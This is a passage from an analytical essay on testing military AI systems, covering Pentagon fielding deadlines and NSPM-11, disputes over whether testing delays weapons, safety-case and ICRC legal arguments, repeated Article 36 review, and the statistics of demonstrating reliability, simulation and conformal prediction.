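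The strategy gave the projects six months, until 9 July, to hold a first demonstration by the people who would use the results. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed that deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. Work was going on, though. In early June the CDAO picked 25 companies for a Swarm Forge event called Crucible 2 (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). On 26 June Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the Pentagon had launched Agent Network. Two days later Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

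The department has chosen companies and announced a launch, but as of early December there is no clear public account of results from any demonstration by users. It may have held demonstrations in private, since the strategy requires reports only to senior officials. The department has also kept changing its rules, and procedures for what it calls "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. The lack of public results weakens the case for fast fielding, which relies on early use to produce evidence. If the department doesn't release that evidence, Congress and the public cannot tell whether it has learned anything.

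### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, which ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, gives more weight to testing than Hegseth's strategy does. It has four "pillars". Adoption means that national security agencies must make frontier models available to their staff "without delay". Adaptation means that they must use commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers. Assurance means that the systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and operate lawfully. Accountability means that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for protecting civil liberties when their organisations use AI.

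The definitions are demanding. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The Air Force's 2021 target-recognition program would have failed that standard as soon as the sensor changed. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system, which agencies can do only if someone keeps watching it after release.

The memorandum doesn't specify whether the "rigorous" testing it requires has to come before fielding. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), thinks that in practice it must. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, he describes the standard as testing a system before deployment, monitoring it while it runs and cutting it off when it goes wrong. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More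 Cautious AI Governance*, sees the passage on testing as a departure from Trump's earlier orders. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 directive, is less sure that the administration will act on its words about accountability.

The director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the NSA, had until 3 October to submit the standard test methods. Two White House officials review the methods before they are published "where appropriate", so some may stay secret. The test range depends on funding from Congress.

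But the memorandum doesn't assign anyone to test particular systems, decide what score is good enough, or stop a deployment that falls short. Kane and Chaudhry complain that it names no office for assurance and directs no funding to it. That is slightly too sweeping, because the NSA's director helps write the methods, but they are right when it comes to applying them. The one-month deadline for agencies to deploy new models, which they attribute to the memorandum, comes from Hegseth's strategy. The memorandum also doesn't mention the operational test office or require evaluators to be independent of the agency that wants the system. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may fill some of these gaps.

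One clause requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It follows a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over limits the company wanted on military use. As a side effect, the clause could help testers by giving the department a chance to test each major update before accepting it. Testing updates first would also slow repairs, so the claim that companies can correct software overnight is less true for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers.

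### Should soldiers decide which AI is trustworthy?

Some supporters of fast fielding also want to change who judges the results. Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, argues that the department will buy whatever its chosen judges value. Engineers would fund laboratory checks and protection against tampering, and would get secure but brittle systems. Lawyers and political appointees would ask for explanations and human approval, largely so that someone can take the blame for failures. Operators would ask for tools that are easy to use and keep working in bad conditions. Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, prefers the operators because they have to decide, under pressure, whether to rely on the machine or go back to a laminated checklist.

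Plummer wants to measure operators' trust and suggests four questions. Does the system work when communications are poor or interrupted? Does it make the user's job mentally easier? Can a unit connect it to its other command-post systems without an engineering degree? Does it fail gracefully or catastrophically?

Three reforms would put this into practice. The head of the CDAO would report directly to the defence secretary and could hold back AI programmes that operators don't trust. Congress would require a formal assessment of operators' trust before a system enters production or service. Congress would also give units money and authority to try out AI in the field and report problems directly to the companies. Plummer would keep the older checks, weighing operators' trust alongside operational tests and cyber security.

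Operators know things that engineers don't, and they can tell at once when a tool is slow or confusing. Plummer mentions new radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field, but this example supports operational testing as much as it supports fielding quickly.

The proposal's weakness is that trust, like any confidence, can be misplaced, and none of the four questions covers how often the system's answers are correct. A survey of trust would also count trust that rests on poor reasons, such as British users' acquaintance with the developers of their software. The assessment would be more useful if it also compared trust with actual performance, as the Pentagon's guidebook already calls for during development.

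### What testing after release would involve

Learning from use requires more than a way for users to report problems. In the earlier example of software that finds missile launchers in drone images, the developer might send a new version every month.

Engineers would first run the new version on a fixed set of old images, some difficult, and compare its score with the previous version's. They might also use a digital twin, a virtual copy of the whole system. Next, the new version would run beside the old one for some days. Crews would see only the old version's output, and analysts would study the images on which the two disagreed. One unit would then use the new version while the others kept the old one. If the new version went wrong, that unit could switch back.

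After that, the system would have to record every image, the software's output, the version number and what the crew did. Analysts would check a random sample of the marked launchers against better evidence, such as a later flight. Commanders would decide in advance how far accuracy could fall before they withdrew the software, because they might be tempted to explain away a month of poor results. Confirmed errors would go to the engineers and into the next set of test images.

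The checking takes a lot of work. If about 85% of the software's marks are right, a random sample of 50 gives an estimate of that figure to within about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 200 to within about five. A small unit might therefore need weeks to confirm that accuracy had dropped.

Missed launchers are much harder to count, because nobody has a reason to look at an image the software did not flag. If one image in 500 shows a launcher and the software misses 15% of launchers, it will miss three of the 20 in a set of 10,000 images. Analysts would have to look through nearly all 10,000 images to find those three. A unit that checked only the alerts would learn about false alarms but almost nothing about misses.

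Private companies that quickly develop complex products work in repeated cycles of design, testing and user feedback, according to GAO. They start with a version that has only the features customers need to find it useful. But they test throughout, including before the first release, so their example doesn't support fielding first and testing later. Kane and Chaudhry likewise argue that "test now, deploy forever" no longer suits models that do many tasks and keep changing. They see this as a reason for the Pentagon to build up its capacity for evaluation before deploying the models more widely.

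### Does testing delay weapons?

The case for speed assumes that testing takes up much of the time between an idea and a usable weapon. The Pentagon has studied this several times and mostly found that the delays testing reveals have other causes.

In June 2011 the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, Ashton Carter, and its chief tester, Michael Gilmore, signed a memo on 40 programmes with significant delays. *DoD testers not to blame for delays* (2011) reported that problems discovered during tests had delayed 37 of them, and had caused much longer delays than the tests themselves. Testing itself delayed seven programmes and was never the principal cause, according to Executive Gov. Carter's signature adds some weight to the memo's findings, because weapons buyers have a motive to blame the testers.

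*Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), by the operational test office (DOT&E), examined 115 programmes that had slipped by at least six months. Most had more than one reason for the delay.

| Reason for delay | Programmes | Share of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found in developmental or operational tests | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 | 53% |
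| Trouble in carrying out the tests | 26 | 23% |

All 26 programmes that had trouble carrying out tests also had at least one other reason for delay. Sixteen belonged to the Navy, which often lacked a ship or a target when testers needed one. However, the office was judging its own work, and it counted reasons for delay without working out how many months each added.

GAO had no such stake in the answer. It asked the armed services which of the 454 programmes that the test office oversaw from 2010 to 2014 had been in serious dispute with the office, and they named 42. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) examined ten of the worst disputes and found that the test office had raised valid concerns in all ten. Three had large actual or possible effects on cost or schedule. For a new destroyer, the office wanted the Navy to fire missiles at an unmanned ship carrying the destroyer's defences,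 which would have cost an extra $320 million to $470 million. It also demanded an explosive shock test of a new aircraft carrier, which could have delayed the ship's deployment by one to six months. Officials in the services also complained that the office took too long to approve test plans, and that its senior staff sometimes rejected plans its junior staff had accepted. The test office estimated that operational testing added about 1% to a programme's cost on average.

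The Missile Defense Agency held only 37% of its flight tests on schedule between 2009 and 2019, according to *Assessing Missile Defense Flight Test Plans* (2023) from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research contractor for the Pentagon. That figure doesn't show whether testing delayed the missiles or the missiles weren't ready to be tested on time.

A supporter of fast fielding can still object to how the test office assigned blame for delays. When a programme stops to fix a fault found in testing, the office attributes the delay to the fault. But the delay also results from a decision to make soldiers wait for the repair, when they might have preferred to have the flawed weapon immediately. The studies don't measure what soldiers lost by waiting.

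They may also overstate how long soldiers waited, because a delay in the tables is often only a delay in approving mass production. Approval for the Reaper drone came more than seven years late without affecting deliveries. The Patriot missile system failed to meet all its main requirements in a 2002 operational test, and the Army went on buying missiles without full approval. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot did well against simple ballistic missiles, as DOT&E says the test had predicted. Its units also shot down two friendly aircraft, one of them the British Tornado, killing three allied airmen. The Army then changed the software and tested each major new version with soldiers. Supporters of fast fielding recommend roughly this approach, and the case shows both the benefits and the dangers of early use.

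Most of these programmes were for ships, aircraft and missiles, so their record is a poor guide to AI. Six months of testing is only about 4% of a 12-year programme, but it can be longer than an AI model's useful life.

GAO doesn't blame testing for the Pentagon's slowness. It compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine" that shows when a programme rests on unrealistic promises. But it concedes that traditional tests, held late in development, do little to speed programmes up. It recommends involving testers when officials first plan a programme, testing in short cycles and asking users for feedback throughout. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. In November 2025, before GAO published them, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test facilities and reduce oversight of tests.

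## The case that some military uses cannot be assured by testing

Some safety engineers and lawyers think that no amount of testing could show whether AI is safe for certain military uses, especially the use of general-purpose models to choose targets. They therefore reject a premise of the dispute over how long testing should take. One of them is Heidy Khlaaf, a former aviation safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes a similar view of some autonomous weapons.

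Their demands differ. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence shows that they are safe. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes a milder complaint, that militaries are adopting AI faster than they test it. More testing would answer that complaint, but not the full argument, which runs as follows:

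1. To be highly confident that a system is safe, engineers must know the conditions it will operate in and the ways it can fail.
2. A general-purpose model used in war has no fixed operating conditions.
3. Nobody can list the ways it can fail.
4. Therefore no test programme can justify high confidence in it.
5. Where errors could kill people, militaries should not rely on a system without high confidence.
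6. Therefore they should not use general-purpose models for such work, or should do so only within narrow limits.

### The argument from safety engineering

The first premise comes from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers write a "safety case" for a dangerous system. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The engineers work out how each part could fail, what harm would follow and what would prevent it. For software that finds missile launchers, one failure might be mistaking a fuel lorry for a launcher, and the safeguard might be a second sensor. If nobody has thought of a failure, the safety case contains no safeguard against it and probably no test for it.

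Aviation regulators also certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, rather than using a general test for vehicles. By the same reasoning, Khlaaf and Myers West think general exams for AI models, such as sets of puzzles, are poor evidence that a model can select targets.

The engineers then compare the remaining risk with a limit. Khlaaf and Myers West give a standard scale, on which more dangerous hazards require higher levels.

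| Safety integrity level | Works when needed | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% to 99% | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 99% to 99.9% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Over 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Engineers use these levels for protective functions such as emergency shutdowns, so the levels apply only roughly to software that identifies targets. Even so, the highest level requires a lot of evidence, since a tester would need almost 30,000 successes in a row to show 99.99% reliability with 95% confidence.

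Someone also has to choose the limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, thought elected institutions should choose it and technical experts should only supply the numbers. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that nobody has set such a limit for military AI and that AI companies are using their own standards instead. A legislature could set one, so the missing limit doesn't show that assurance is impossible.

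The second and third premises are about the models. Staff can ask a general-purpose model almost anything, and the enemy keeps changing the inputs the model will receive. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that training data can quickly lose their value once a war starts, because each side tries to act in ways the other doesn't expect. The models' failures are also hard to predict. In one experiment, researchers gave a picture of a cat the grey skin texture of an elephant, and image classifiers labelled it an elephant. Khlaaf and Myers West add that training a model for general tasks gives it more ways to fail than training it for one military task.

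Militaries often connect several AI programs, so one program's mistakes become the next one's input. If four programs in a row are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent and never corrected, the whole chain is right only 81% of the time. In an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf said that an Israeli language model had read an Arabic word meaning "payment" as "payload" and that people ended up on a target list, though someone caught the error.

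Some of Khlaaf's evidence is weaker than the argument needs. Khlaaf put the accuracy and reliability of such systems at 30% to 60% in the interview, and wrote in a separate statement that generative AI is often only 50% accurate, but gave no source for either figure. Khlaaf and Myers West also say that today's models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. This claim is too strong, because the model that Khaitan and colleagues tested solved some open geometry problems. But the model was also overconfident in that test, which supports the third premise because it shows that a model can succeed at new tasks while neither its own confidence nor its users' judgment reveals where it will fail.

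### The ICRC's legal argument

The laws of war forbid weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that forces can't direct them at a specific military target or limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies this rule to autonomous weapons. Because users don't choose the exact target, time or place of each strike, a commander has to judge before switching the weapon on whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. If nobody can understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do, the ICRC regards using it as "tantamount to blind firing".

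The ICRC thinks this would probably already make some weapons unlawful, including those that keep learning during an attack and complex swarms whose behaviour people can describe only in probabilities. Artillery fire is also a matter of probability, but gunners have measured how shells scatter, while nobody has measured how a swarm behaves against an enemy it has never met.

The ICRC treats landmines as simple autonomous weapons. States restricted them in 1980 and 1996, and most states agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. Testing can show that such a mine reliably explodes when someone steps on it, but a mine that passes the test still can't distinguish a soldier from a child.

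Some of this thinking appears in the draft conclusions of a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft would ban weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, and would require tests in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A United Nations transcript records that the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. They passed it to a conference due in November, where the ICRC hoped states would agree to negotiate a treaty.

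### Article 36 and weapons that change after review

Many states already have a duty to check whether new weapons are lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, covers any new weapon, means or method of warfare. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own rules require legal reviews.

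The reviewer, usually a military lawyer, considers how and where forces expect to use the weapon and whether they could do so lawfully. The lawyer relies on testers to explain what the weapon does. Britain reviews weapons at key stages of procurement, and Belgium reopens a review when relevant new information appears. But *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) reports that few states carry out such reviews, and few of those disclose how they do it. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. The ICRC says it does when these systems influence how forces use weapons.

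Legal review suits a rifle, which stays much the same after the lawyer approves it. The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects, but software can change through many small updates, none of which clearly calls for a new review. If a model learns in the field, its review could be out of date as soon as someone uses it. Kwik thinks lawyers often exaggerate this danger, because small adjustments inside a network seldom transform its behaviour. A military can also freeze the model, but then the model can't adapt to the enemy. Replacing one commercial model with another is a much bigger change, and the Pentagon wants to field new models within 30 days of their release.

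Kwik is more worried about faults that were there all along, and gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from one particular angle, causes the software to make errors. Testers had included the region's clothing but not that angle. In the second, officers under pressure phrase their questions to a language model urgently. That phrasing shifts the model towards speed at the expense of accuracy, and many of the targets it helps them approve turn out to be civilians.

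Neither system has changed, so a rule requiring a new review after a modification would not apply. Directive 3000.09 has the same gap, because it requires a new senior review only after substantial changes.

### Repeated review through a system's life

Kwik proposes treating every approval as provisional. Reviewers would keep evaluating a system after it enters service, collecting data from the field without waiting for complaints. When they learned something important, they would change the approval immediately. Software companies and drug regulators already work in a similar way.

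In the drone example, reviewers might forbid flights in regions where people wear the clothing. They would probably withdraw approval from the language model altogether. Telling officers to write calmly wouldn't be enough, because a model that responds to urgency may also respond to other moods.

Formal reviews may take longer than a month, so Kwik also wants commanders to monitor results during an operation. One platoon might dismiss a mistaken killing as a freak accident, but reports from several platoons would show a pattern. Commanders could then stop using the drones near civilians before engineers found the cause.

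All this takes money and staff that poorer states may not have. Article 36 mentions no stage after adoption, so Kwik recommends repeated review without claiming that the law already requires it. Repeated review also depends on records that some forces don't keep. A US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without that information, reviewers can't connect a series of wrongful strikes to the software behind them.

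Kwik agrees with the sceptics that nobody can test such systems exhaustively, but doesn't conclude that militaries must avoid them. A reviewer who reasonably believes a system is lawful could approve it, then revise that judgement. But civilians may die before the reviewer learns of a fault.

### Can limits on use restore the missing conditions?

Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, disputes the premise that a model used in war has no fixed operating conditions. Callahan works for Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Callahan proposes asking whether a specific system does its task lawfully in a specific context, rather than whether AI in general is trustworthy. Testers could show the system thousands of ambiguous scenes, such as convoys of identical pickup trucks that both civilians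 and fighters drive.

The ICRC relies on much the same idea when it proposes limits on autonomous weapons. It would restrict them to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to places without civilians. It would also limit the area, duration and number of strikes, and have a person supervise the weapon and switch it off if necessary. Guns that defend warships against missiles already work within most of these limits. Land battles are harder to simplify, though Kwik notes that a force may be able to do so on ground it almost completely controls.

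A military can also restrict a general-purpose model to one job. If the job is translating intercepted messages, testers can compare the model's translations with those of human translators in each dialect. Khlaaf and Myers West call for assessments of specific uses, so their argument is a stronger case against approving a model for general use than against using one at all.

Callahan's reply is less effective against the premise that nobody can list the model's failures. The language model in Kwik's hypothetical had only one job, and it still failed because of how officers phrased their questions. Tests of specific uses can find faults that general exams would miss. For example, Scale AI and CSIS found that language models recommended escalation more often to the United States or Britain than to China, Russia or India. But testers who find one such bias still don't know how many others remain.

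### Is human judgement any better assured?

Soldiers misidentify targets too, and no one writes safety cases for human analysts. In the 2024 figures that Air Force Times cited, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, which would not meet even the lowest safety integrity level. This is an objection to the premise that, where errors could kill, militaries should never rely on a system without high confidence in it. If they already rely on people who fall short of that standard, banning software that makes fewer mistakes would lead to more deaths.

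Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a benchmark for AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This difference matters even when AI makes fewer errors overall. Suppose human crews wrongly flag 500 of 10,000 civilian vehicles, spread across many types, while software wrongly flags only 400, all of them the same model of lorry. Anyone who drives that lorry is in much greater danger with the software than with human crews. Concentrated errors are easier to find and correct, though, if someone is looking for them.

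This is a good reason to examine how errors are distributed as well as how many there are, but the comparison with people still matters, because a commander who rejects the software has to choose targets some other way. The ICRC accepts that careful use of decision-support systems can reduce the risk to civilians. The reply is therefore enough to reject a blanket ban on software that has done better than people in a fair trial, but it can't justify software that nobody has compared with people.

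### Matching reliance to the evidence

Even if no test can justify high confidence in a model, a military might still use it for work that requires less confidence. An analyst could use it to choose which images to look at first, for example, but not which vehicles to strike. This is an objection only to the argument's final step, from a lack of high confidence to a ban. It is also consistent with ordinary safety engineering, which requires more confidence when the danger is greater. The ICRC similarly recommends limiting decision-support systems to tasks and contexts for which forces have rigorously tested and reviewed them.

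Khlaaf objects that the differences between the grades can disappear in practice, because operators prone to automation bias can defer to a system's advice so readily that it becomes the decision. Khlaaf therefore argues that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable to recommend targets. That follows only if operators catch few of the models' errors, which is an empirical question.

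The objection does show that a military has to grade a system's risk by what people do with its output, however the manual describes the system. Sorting images is low-risk only if analysts examine the top-ranked images before anyone acts on them, and sometimes check the lowest-ranked ones.

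## What a test result says about performance in war

A short test can show that an AI system is much worse than its makers believe, but showing that a system is very reliable takes a long test. Either result applies to combat only if the trials resemble combat, and no statistical formula can guarantee that they do.

### How many successes prove reliability

As noted earlier, a detector with reliability *R* has a chance of *Rⁿ* of finding all *n* launchers in a test, provided the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. Testers who want to claim a reliability of at least *R* ask how often a detector that only just reached *R* would produce such a perfect run by luck. They accept the claim if that chance is no more than 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence level they have chosen:

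Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln *R* ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Since *R* is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln R

To show 95% reliability with 90% confidence, testers need 45 successes without a failure (−2.303 / −0.0513 = 44.9, rounded up). For 99% reliability with 95% confidence, they need the 299 successes mentioned earlier (−2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). Each failure they allow increases the number of trials needed.

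| Claim | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% reliability, 90% confidence | 45 | 77 | 105 |
| 99% reliability, 95% confidence | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Short tests also reject good systems. A detector that is 99% reliable has only a 64% chance of getting through 45 trials without a failure, so it would fail a test meant to show 95% reliability more than a third of the time. Testers have to choose the number of permitted failures in advance. If they extend the test after each failure until the detector passes, the stated confidence level is no longer valid.

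Statistical confidence describes the test procedure. At 90% confidence, no more than one in ten detectors that fell short of the required reliability would pass. The probability that a detector that passed is good enough may not be 90%, because it also depends on what testers knew beforehand. Testers who considered every reliability from 0% to 100% equally likely would need 44 successes to reach a 90% probability, one fewer than they would need for 90% confidence. Good evidence from similar older equipment could reduce the number much further, but new AI systems seldom have it.

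The rule requires the most testing for rare, deadly errors. Kalra and Paddock applied it to self-driving cars in their RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. If the cars did kill people at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Crashes of all kinds are much more common, so a few million miles without one would show that the cars crash no more often than human drivers. If they did crash at the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would still take about 50 million miles.

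A military has the same difficulty with an air-defence system that might attack a friendly aircraft once in 100,000 encounters. It can measure the system's common mistakes on a test range, but it has to limit the risk of such a rare attack by other means, such as a second sensor or a rule about where the system may fire.

### How few failures refute a claim

Suppose a developer claims that a detector is 90% reliable, and it finds only five of ten launchers. If the claim were true, the chance of five or fewer successes would be

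P(X ≤ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 5

Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the ten trials succeed. The sum is about 0.0016, or one in 600. Either the result was rare bad luck or the claim is false for these conditions.

Ten labelled images from the new sensor would probably have been enough to expose the overconfidence of the Air Force's 2021 program, because a program that is right only 25% of the time has a 98% chance of getting five or fewer of ten right.

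Ten trials are much less useful for detecting modest overconfidence. A detector that is 80% reliable finds at least eight of ten launchers 68% of the time, and one that is 90% reliable does so 93% of the time, so a score of eight hardly distinguishes them. Even finding all ten supports only the claim that the detector is at least 79% reliable, at 90% confidence.

Proving high reliability may take months, but a unit with a few labelled examples from its own area could check for gross overconfidence in a day. This weakens the argument that testing must cause delay. The unit would do best to start with the conditions in which it has most reason to doubt the system. The system's score on these tests would be a poor estimate of its average reliability, because the unit deliberately chose hard cases.

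### What breaks the sums

O'Brien (2025), a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, writes in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* that statistics based on passes and failures require trials to be independent and interchangeable. The paper is about large language models (LLMs), but the same conditions apply to image software.

Drone video easily breaks the first. Suppose testers collect 300 images of launchers from ten flights, 30 from each. If the software recognises a launcher in one frame, it will probably recognise the same launcher in the next. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a sample is worth with the formula

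n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of images from each flight and ρ is the correlation between results from the same flight. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 images are worth about 19 independent trials. A perfect score would then support a claim of roughly 86% reliability at 95% confidence, although a tester who counted every image would have claimed 99%.

Trials stop being interchangeable when some are harder than others and the mix changes. Imagine a detector that finds 98% of bare launchers but only 40% of those under a certain kind of net. If one launcher in 20 has a net during the test, the detector scores 95%. An enemy who notices that netted launchers survive will put nets on all of them, and the score will fall to 40% even though the software hasn't changed. Weather doesn't respond to a detector, so calculations that work for fog can fail against an opponent. An opposing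 force in the test may discover that the nets work before the enemy does, but only if it has the time and freedom to try new methods.

Engineers can usually estimate how a conventional machine will behave between two tested conditions. If a radar works at 10 and 20 kilometres, physics gives them good reason to expect it to work at 15. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* warns that machine learning has no comparable underlying theory, and that small changes in input can cause chaotic changes in output. The department concludes that comprehensive testing is unrealistic for many such systems. Testers must therefore judge how far their results apply to untested conditions with less evidence than they would have for a conventional machine.

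### Spreading trials over conditions

Design of experiments helps testers learn as much as possible from a small number of trials. For each of its four conditions, the eight-mission plan described earlier compares four missions at one setting with four at the other. A tester who changed one condition at a time would need 20 missions to make the same comparisons, four in the standard conditions and four more for each change.

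The Operational Test and Evaluation Force's *OT Statistical Test Design and Analysis Handbook* (2020), a guide for the US Navy's testers, explains how to plan such a test. Testers first choose what to measure, then pick the conditions to vary and the settings for each. They also decide how large a difference would matter to a crew. An analyst works out how many runs the testers need to detect a difference of that size.

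Choosing what to measure can save testers more effort than any other decision. Recording only success or failure may require five to ten times as much data as recording a quantity. Testers of a launcher detector, for example, could record the distance at which it first finds each launcher. If it finds them at nine kilometres in clear air but at four in haze, a few runs will reveal the problem. A count of successes might hide it, because the detector found the launcher every time.

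The Navy usually aims for 80% power, the chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size, and 80% confidence, which here means the chance of correctly finding no effect when there is none. A test that just meets this goal would miss one in five real effects of that size. The handbook advises analysts to weigh the consequences of each kind of mistake before choosing these figures, and a weapon that might hit civilians seems to call for higher ones.

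Some conditions are hard to change between test runs. Testers who alternated between day and night could complete only two runs a day. They can instead do three runs in the late afternoon, wait an hour for darkness and do three more. Grouping the runs this way usually lowers their chance of detecting an effect of darkness on its own to below 50%, though they can still find out whether darkness affects one mode of the system more than another. Seasons are even harder to change, so the handbook recommends separate test plans for summer and winter, which costs more and still doesn't allow a proper statistical comparison between them.

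Testers can't vary everything, so the handbook advises them to focus on conditions that strongly affect performance and that crews will meet often. Rare conditions get only a demonstration of perhaps one or two runs. This is sensible for weather but risky for anything the enemy controls, such as the nets.

After the test, analysts have to check which runs took place. In one of the handbook's examples, the testers never tried medium-sized threats above 100 metres. Counting the runs by size and by altitude separately would not have revealed the gap, because there were enough runs with medium-sized threats and enough above 100 metres. According to the handbook, nothing is known about the system's performance under that combination of conditions, however well it did elsewhere.

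### When simulation can replace live trials

Simulation could supply the thousands of trials that test ranges can't, including events too expensive or secret to stage live. In its 2024 manual on operational tests of AI, the Pentagon tells testers to combine live systems with simulated ones to explore failures safely. But it treats simulation as a complement to live data, and requires testers to check how faithfully a simulation represents the system and its surroundings.

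The main way to check a simulation is to run the same missions live and in simulation, then compare the results. A small test might miss a large difference, so finding no significant difference isn't enough. The Operational Test and Evaluation Force describes a stricter method. Testers decide beforehand how big a difference they could accept, say five percentage points in either direction, and use the simulation only if the data rule out anything bigger. A simulation with random elements also has to be run several times with identical inputs, so that analysts know how much its results vary by chance.

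More runs do not make a simulation more realistic. If the simulated launchers are easier to see than real ones, a million runs will give a very precise score that is too high. Image software is especially vulnerable to this problem because it may rely on details that the simulation's designers considered unimportant. Shaya's radar networks could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it, so a simulator with accurate vehicles but unrealistic ground might give badly misleading scores.

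It's also hard to simulate enemy equipment that nobody on the test team has examined. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal year 2025 acknowledges that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated, detailed models of them. Testers of the Navy's recent shipboard electronic warfare systems had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. A year earlier, DOT&E wrote that digital models need live data to keep them consistent with real operations.

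Simulation can therefore replace live trials for conditions that fall between those in which testers have already compared the two, particularly when well-understood physics governs the outcome, as in a missile's flight. It provides much weaker evidence about a new decoy or an enemy's next tactic, but testers can still use it to choose which live trials are most worth running.

### Guaranteed error rates and rare targets

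Aaron Roth explained conformal prediction, a method with a guaranteed error rate, at the Army workshop. It produces a set of possible answers, and the guarantee is about how often the set includes the right one. For a blurred photograph of a small animal, the set might be squirrel, weasel and muskrat. A bigger set means more uncertainty, and its contents show an analyst the alternatives.

To apply the method to vehicles, engineers would take these steps:

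1. They set aside labelled images that the model has not trained on.
2. For each image, they calculate a score for how badly the model's answer fits the true label. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave that label.
3. They find the threshold that about 95% of the scores fall below.
4. For a new image, they calculate the same score for every possible label and keep the labels that do not exceed the threshold.

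Suppose the threshold is 0.85, and for a new image the model gives a lorry a probability of 0.60, a launcher 0.25, a tank 0.10 and a bus 0.05. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives scores of 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. Only the lorry and the launcher score below the threshold, so the set contains those two. An analyst shown only the top answer would see "lorry", but one shown the set would know to look again because it also includes the launcher.

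The guarantee is an average over all images. According to the National Academies' summary, Roth warned that a group making up less than 5% of the data might get no protection. For example, if 400 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, a 95% guarantee still allows about 500 sets that leave out the true label. If the model handles launchers badly, those 500 could include the sets for all 400 launchers.

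| Vehicles | Number | Sets containing the true label | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 9,600 | 9,500 | 99% |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **9,500** | **95%** |

The software has met its guarantee, but it is useless for finding launchers. An accuracy score can hide the same failure, but here a commander might stop checking for that failure because of the word "guarantee".

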